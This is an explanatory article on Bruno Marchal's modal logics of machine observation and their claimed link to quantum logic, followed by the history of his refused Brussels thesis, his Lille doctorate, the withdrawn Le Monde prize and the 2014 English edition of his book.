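The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that people are not machines. In the 2004 paper, Marchal answers that the theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which ones we are. This agrees with his treatment of the substitution level as a bet. He also suggests that this limit may explain why people are reluctant to accept a digital body, since the knower cannot identify itself with any machine described to it.

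### From knowledge to observation

The traveller in the copying argument could safely predict that he would drink coffee, because every copy of him would. If no booth rebuilt him, there would be no copies, so it would be true both that every copy drinks coffee and that every copy goes without. A useful notion of certainty therefore has to require at least one continuation.

Modal logic has the same problem. Logicians often read □p as "p holds in every world accessible from here", and in a world from which no other is accessible, □p is true for every p, even ⊥. Marchal therefore defines observation, written ■p, as "□p and ◇p". For p to be certain, it has to hold in all the continuations, and at least one continuation has to exist. Observation then obeys a law that provability lacks, that if p is certain, not-p is not certain.

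Marchal's work with Smets influenced this choice. Smets studied belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probability, and after a year of discussion he and Marchal concluded that a modal logic with this law captured some aspects of these functions.

The machine's own logic of observation is Z, and the logic of what is true about its observations is Z*. They differ because ■⊤ amounts to the machine's consistency, which is true but which it cannot prove. Marchal also combines all three conditions to represent sensation:

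| Marchal's reading | Definition | What the machine can prove | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | □p | G | G* |
| Knowledge | □p and p | S4Grz | S4Grz |
| Observation | □p and ◇p | Z | Z* |
| Sensation | □p and ◇p and p | X | X* |

For a sound machine, all four definitions pick out the same sentences. They have different logics only because the machine cannot prove that they coincide. Marchal suggests that felt qualities such as pain correspond to truths about observation and sensation that the machine cannot prove. The logic allows for such qualities but does not show that the machine feels anything.

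### The formula p → □◇p

Marchal then brings in the Universal Dovetailer, the program that runs all programs, by letting p stand only for Σ1 ("sigma one") sentences, which a finite search can confirm if they are true. One example is "This program eventually reaches that state." Running the program long enough will confirm the sentence if it is true, but the search may never end if it is false. The machine proves every true Σ1 sentence, and can prove that it does, so it proves p → □p for every Σ1 sentence p. A subscript 1 marks the logics restricted in this way, such as Z1 and Z1*.

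Marchal is looking for the formula p → □◇p, which logicians call B. In the observation sense it becomes p → ■◆p, where ◆p means that not-p is not certain, or equivalently "◇p or □p". Suppose p is a true Σ1 sentence.

1. The machine proves p, so it also proves □p, and therefore "◇p or □p". This gives □◆p, the first half of ■◆p.
2. Since □p is true, ◆p is true. A sound machine never disproves a truth, so it does not disprove ◆p. This gives ◇◆p, the other half.

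The formula therefore belongs to Z1*, but it is not in Z1 because step 2 uses the machine's soundness. For instance, if p is 0 = 0, ◇◆p amounts to the machine's consistency, which the machine cannot prove.

### How close this comes to quantum physics

In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed that statements about quantum experiments follow a logic of their own. Dalla Chiara and Giuntini (2008), in *Quantum Logics*, give the example of an electron whose spin is certainly up in the x direction. Its spin in the y direction is undetermined, yet "up or down in y" is true. The distributive law of ordinary logic fails here, because "up in x, and either up or down in y" is true but neither "up in x and up in y" nor "up in x and down in y" is.

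Goldblatt (1974), in *Semantic analysis of orthologic*, connected orthologic, a weak form of quantum logic, with the modal logic B, whose characteristic axiom is p → □◇p. His translation replaces each basic sentence p with □◇p and each "not A" with □(not A), and leaves "and" unchanged. A formula is valid in orthologic exactly when its translation is valid in B. *Fundamental Logic Through the Lens of Modality* (Holliday and Massas, 2026) presents this alongside Gödel's older translation of intuitionistic logic into S4. Marchal had used Gödel's translation for the knower, and finding its quantum counterpart for observation struck him as a miracle.

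Marchal immediately acknowledges a problem, which is that logic B includes the rule of necessitation and Z1* does not. Z1* also doesn't allow the weaker step from p → q to ■p → ■q. In the 2004 paper, Marchal argues that the formula for basic sentences is enough to apply Goldblatt's translation, but a simple test shows that it is not. In orthologic, p is equivalent to not-not-p, which the translation turns into □◇□◇p. Let p be 0 = 0 again. In the observation sense, ■◆p is then equivalent to the machine's consistency, which is true. For ■◆■◆p to be true, the machine would have to prove that if it is consistent, it would stay consistent with its own consistency added as an axiom. The enlarged machine would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The translation of p is therefore true and the translation of not-not-p is not, so the direct translation does not give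 orthologic.

Marchal found another candidate after Éric Vandenbussche corrected a mistake of his. Marchal had thought that restricting S4Grz to Σ1 sentences made the box meaningless, because p already implies □p, so "□p and p" is just p. Vandenbussche pointed out that this does not extend to compound sentences, since the negation of a Σ1 sentence, for example, is usually not Σ1. The box therefore keeps its meaning in the restricted logic, S4Grz1, which has both formula B and necessitation. Marchal took this as a new pointer towards quantum logic. But S4Grz1 also keeps all the laws of S4, and in S4 the sentences that Goldblatt's translation produces obey classical logic, including the distributive law.

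Even a complete match with B would be weak evidence about physics. The formula holds for any mutual relation, such as living within a mile of someone. If it is raining at one house, then everyone living within a mile of it has a rainy house within a mile. Quantum states are also related mutually, but so are many other things. Orthologic is also weaker than the logic of quantum theory. Dalla Chiara and Giuntini explain that one must add the orthomodular law, and that even this leaves out principles that hold in Hilbert space, the theory's mathematical setting.

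The book leaves open which quantum logic, if any, the machine's observations follow, and whether they violate Bell's inequalities, which are limits on correlations that quantum systems can exceed. Finding complete axioms for the Z logics is another open problem in the book. Marchal lists an unpublished 2005 manuscript in which Vandenbussche axiomatises Z, Z*, Z1 and Z1*. Marchal hoped eventually to recover Hilbert space and use it to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics. So far his logics can express that an outcome is certain, but not the probability that a traveller will find himself in Washington.

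## The prize, the unpublished manuscript and the English edition, 1995 to 2026

Marchal wrote up these arguments in a thesis that Brussels refused, in a shorter thesis that Lille accepted, and finally in the book. The book ends with his success at Lille. Its introduction describes publication by Grasset, a Paris publisher, as still to come, so other sources are needed for what happened next.

### A refusal in Brussels, a doctorate in Lille

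Marchal wrote *Conscience et mécanisme*, then about 300 pages long, between 1989 and 1992. Over the next two years he rewrote some chapters, expanded the one on dreams, and added Lisp programs to illustrate the technical notions. By the end of 1994 it had 750 pages, and Marchal admits he was starting to resemble the researchers who never finish. Philippe Smets, the head of IRIDIA, told him the thesis was done and he must submit it. Smets was very sceptical of the results but thought they deserved a doctorate.

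Marchal wanted to submit his thesis to the Catholic University of Louvain, where logicians had always received him well. Smets thought this would be an insult to their own university, and he was tired of what he called Marchal's paranoia about it. Marchal gave in and submitted the thesis in Brussels early in 1995.

By Marchal's account, Smets proposed about fifteen examiners, about ten from other departments of the university and the rest from outside. After months of argument, Marchal received what he took for official notice that the faculty had accepted the thesis and only had to fix a date for the oral examination. He sent copies to fifty people. On 26 September 1995 a secretary telephoned to tell him who was on the panel. It included Smets but none of the people he had proposed. The secretary rang again the next day to say that the panel had a different chair.

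The panel first had to decide whether the thesis was fit to be examined, which is normally a formality. Smets went to the meeting and reported that the panel had judged the thesis unacceptable, with no appeal. Marchal never got to speak, so he later described the thesis as neither defended nor attacked.

Marchal has given two versions of the panel's reasons. In the book, the written report is a single page with the title, the word "unacceptable" and little else, and its message is that everything was correct but nothing was original. In 2014, in an online discussion after Standish announced the translation, Marchal called it a "not that bad report" in which no expert saw a flaw but a philosopher was not convinced. In both versions nobody found a mistake, but the grounds for refusal differ. Marchal blames the refusal on an academic who, he alleges, had obstructed him since his student days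 and harassed and defamed him, but the book gives only his side.

Professors Paul Gochet, a logician at Liège, and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at Lille, then offered to supervise him. Marchal chose Delahaye, to whom Gochet had sent his papers some years earlier. Marchal first had to take a two-year diploma in computer science. Delahaye urged him to write as clearly as possible and to emphasise the reversal, which he considered the most original part.

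Marchal defended *Calculabilité, physique et cognition* at Lille on 2 June 1998. Delahaye saw all the Belgian number plates in the car park and asked, a little worried, whether the visitors were opponents, but they were mostly friends. Gochet stopped after six questions, and the examiners congratulated Marchal warmly. Marchal wrote in 2014 that they had given him the best grade.

The Lille thesis left out most of the Brussels one, so the two universities judged different texts, and the acceptance at Lille is weak evidence about the 750 pages as a whole. But another panel did find the central argument original enough for a doctorate.

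### Delahaye's article

In 1998, five months before the defence, Delahaye introduced Marchal's work to readers of the popular science magazine Pour la Science in his article *Le monde des machines*. He was Marchal's supervisor and so not a neutral judge, but he raised several difficulties.

He praised Marchal's care and learning in computability, logic and the formalisms of quantum mechanics. He also thought universities made life hard for anyone who combined such subjects. He joked that it was easier to win acceptance for a study of how wind direction affects the sexual practices of one-legged ants on Easter Island.

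Delahaye opened with a fable set in 2098. Doctors have replaced most of Monsieur Martin's organs. When tests show that his brain is diseased, they replace it with a computer. He goes home to his family and notices no change. The hospital then discovers that a technician misread the tests and the old brain is healthy, so the doctor puts it into an artificial body identical to the first. This second Monsieur Martin goes home and finds his double.

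Delahaye illustrated first-person indeterminacy by sending his traveller to both the Moon and Mars. He gave each destination a probability of one half and pointed out that this uncertainty is harder to remove than the quantum kind. Some physicists have proposed hidden variables that would make quantum events deterministic, but even if every law of physics were deterministic, the traveller would still not know where he would find himself.

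Delahaye then supposed that a machine on Saturn secretly intercepts the signal and builds a third traveller, and asked whether the probability of each destination is now a third. If so, the right odds depend on a machine that the traveller knows nothing about. Next, he supposed that a machine stores the signal and builds another copy every hour for ever. He asked how likely the traveller is to be copy number 1,432, and answered that no theory of probability seems to fit. If all the copies are equally likely, their probabilities add up to zero or infinity, never to 1. The Universal Dovetailer also produces infinitely many copies, so Delahaye, who was Marchal's supervisor, had described the problem of the missing measure in print before the thesis was defended.

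Delahaye also thought the argument used a premise he had not yet stated. Digital mechanism, as he defined it, holds that a precise enough description of a person captures that person's whole mental identity. Concluding that the Dovetailer runs our minds also requires functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. He therefore listed mechanism, functionalism and arithmetical realism as the three premises.

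The book lists Church's thesis where Delahaye lists functionalism. The difference is partly in wording, because anyone who makes Marchal's mechanist bet has already accepted that the original material doesn't matter. Delahaye's list is still useful because it separates the claim that a computer could imitate a brain from the claim that the imitation would be someone.

Delahaye found arithmetical realism hard to reject when it covers only numbers and programs, although he noted that intuitionist philosophers of mathematics do reject it. He argued that a program that calculates prime numbers exists as a mathematical structure even if nobody has written it. Marchal extends this to minds. But in a caption, Delahaye suggested that readers who found the conclusion unbelievable might give up arithmetical realism instead of mechanism.

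Delahaye was cautious about the physics. Marchal's logic resembled the quantum logic of Birkhoff and von Neumann, but Delahaye wrote that it was "too early to say" whether this was the beginning of a reconstruction of physics from the theory of computation. He said a successful derivation would oblige people to take the theory seriously, but he did not dare to say that it would prove the theory. He reprinted the article in one of his own books in 2002.

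### The prize and the missing book

The *Le Monde* prize for university research was new at the time, having begun in 1997. According to Le Monde (2015), it rewards the first work of young French-speaking researchers that might influence science, the economy, society or the arts. ABG's *14th 'Le Monde' Awards for Research*, a notice from a French careers association for people with doctorates, gives the prize's aim as popularising and spreading their work. A jury with that aim looks for interesting research that deserves a wider public, and its choice does not certify a proof. Marchal wrote in 2014 that it was not a scientific prize, although mathematicians and computer scientists sat on the jury.

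Marchal says he won the prize about eight months after his defence, which would be early in 1999, though the prize was dated 1998. His list of publications includes a 1999 article by Catherine Lefrançois in the periodical *Sphère d'Échange* that gives his account some outside support. Its title translates as "A *Le Monde* prize for a thesis defended at USTL" (the science university at Lille). The title does not name Marchal, but the university and date fit.

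Marchal gives two accounts of how the book came about, and both could be true, but only the second describes a commission. In the introduction, he says that the philosopher Edgar Morin, who headed the jury, urged all the winners to write in a human and personal way, and that this made him decide to tell the whole story. In 2014 he wrote that *Le Monde* and Grasset had asked him for the history of the thesis because they found the thesis too technical for a large audience. He warned them that he would have to describe harassment at a university, and they replied that this was the point. He also says he checked each chapter with them as he wrote.

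The last page of the manuscript is dated 19 May 2000. In February 2004 Marchal told the Everything List that he had finished the book in 2001, perhaps meaning a later revision. He said he was still waiting for it to appear, "without any explanations". By then he planned to put the French text on his web page. His list of publications, which runs to 2007, still marks the book "À paraître" (forthcoming). He says Grasset was still promising to publish it four years after receiving the manuscript.

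The publisher's page for the English edition describes the book as commissioned by *Le Monde* and adds that "mysteriously, the prize was withdrawn, and the book never published". In his 2014 announcement, Standish likewise called the prize "mysteriously revoked". Standish publishes the English edition, so the two accounts are not independent.

When a reader of the announcement asked why the prize had been revoked, Marchal wrote that Grasset had given up its contract with the prize, that the money never came, and that in 2009 his name disappeared from the online list of the 1998 laureates. He did not mention any letter or decision revoking the prize, so "withdrawn" may be the translators' summary of these events. He suspects that part of the academic world did not want his story to become public. Several searches have found neither a list of the 1998 laureates nor a statement by *Le Monde*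 on the matter.

Later notices show that the prize used other publishers, which fits one part of Marchal's account. By the fourteenth edition, in 2011, Presses Universitaires de France was publishing the winning theses in the humanities and social sciences, while the winning scientists each wrote an article for a supplement to *Le Monde*. In 2015 the scientists' summaries were to appear in *Pour la Science* and in a book from Éditions Le Pommier. If Grasset left the scheme while Marchal's manuscript was waiting, that alone could explain why the book never appeared, even if no one objected to its contents.

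A change of publisher would not explain the missing money or the missing name. Neither later notice mentions a cash award, but the terms may have been different in 1998. The name could have been dropped from the list by mistake or removed deliberately. An archived copy of the list from before 2009 would at least show that the name was once there.

### Into English

Kim Jones, a member of the Everything List, first tried to translate the Brussels thesis. Standish, his co-translator, later called this a monumental task that Jones would never have finished. The Lille thesis was much shorter, but it left out some of the motivation and many of the connections between the ideas. In "Le secret de l'amibe", Marchal told a human story and had reason to explain background that a technical thesis only cites. The book was also at least his third attempt to explain the argument, and Standish thought his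 explanations improved over time.

Jones posted his second instalment of Marchal's book on 7 March 2009. It covered the introduction and the start of the second chapter. A comparison with the published text shows how much the translators changed:

| Jones's draft, 2009 | Published translation |
|---|---|
| "philosophers, physicians and the man in the street" | "philosophers, physicists and the man in the street" |
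| "the match between rationalism and elitism" | "the contrast of rationalism and elitism" |
| "a non-justified proposition or an error" | "disagree with one of the assumptions or show an error" |
| "a reversal of the naturalist or materialist idea" | "a falling-from-grace of the naturalist or materialist idea" |

The first two changes correct the meaning. Marchal is discussing whether physics is the fundamental science, and he goes on to quote Karl Popper against intellectual authority. In the draft, a sceptical reader must point to an unjustified step or an error. The third change, in the published version, also lets the reader reject a premise, which suits an argument that starts from a hypothesis. The last change is a loss because the original sentence introduces the reversal.

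Standish announced the Kindle edition on 4 March 2014, after what he described as about four years of work. He wanted to inspect a printed copy before approving the paperback for sale, and arranged for paperback buyers to get the Kindle version free. At least one member of the discussion group had the paperback by 9 April. The book is now also available as a free PDF, dated 12 August 2023, under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it if they credit Marchal.

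The English edition includes material written after the May 2000 manuscript. One footnote gives a newer address for the Everything List and refers readers to Standish's 2006 book *Theory of Nothing* for a summary of the list's early years. Another contains Vandenbussche's correction about the logic of knowledge, but the mistaken sentence is still in the main text.

A footnote in the PDF's ninth chapter refers to an appendix on Church's thesis, but the table of contents lists none. The index lists pages as high as 139, although the last chapter ends on page 99. The index's page numbers probably come from a different layout.

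### The readers

The first English readers mostly knew the arguments already. Standish announced the book to the Everything List and a second group, Fabric of Alternate Reality, whose members had debated Marchal's ideas with him for years. Google's archive shows only 50 views for the thread. Jason Resch, who later defended Marchal's duplication argument against John Clark, was anxious to get the paperback. David Nyman, who was reading the Kindle version, found it "very enlightening on many fronts" and was appalled by how Marchal had been treated. It reminded him of how a senior colleague had warned the physicist Max Tegmark that publishing on unfashionable foundational questions could harm his career.

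Two days before Nyman wrote, Marchal had told another member that he was not complaining. He wrote that without the harassment he would still be a researcher in mathematical logic, waiting for retirement to return to his childhood questions. The thread soon turned to whether Everett's account of quantum mechanics counts as science.

Joseph Knight wrote that the book had helped answer his question of how anyone came up with the Universal Dovetailer argument. He was translating parts of the Lille thesis for his own use, with weak French and Google Translate, and had reached the chapter on machines that obey Löb's theorem. For him, the book supplied the background that Standish had found missing from the thesis.

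A reader from outside this circle found the book harder. 1001 Books Read's *The Amoeba's Secret by Bruno Marchal (2014, ISBN 9781495992797)* (2025) is a short blog post by someone who discovered the book through the website Always Asking and bought it from Amazon in May 2021 for 19.99. The blogger took it for an autobiography, thought it "seemed to be about" mechanism or computationalism, and noted the many references to Gödel, Church, Kleene and Tarski. Parts of it were "beyond anything I could understand", including the eighth chapter, which moves from the childhood story to the modal logics G and G*. The post also reproduces the back cover, which calls the book the most accessible introduction to Marchal's ideas.
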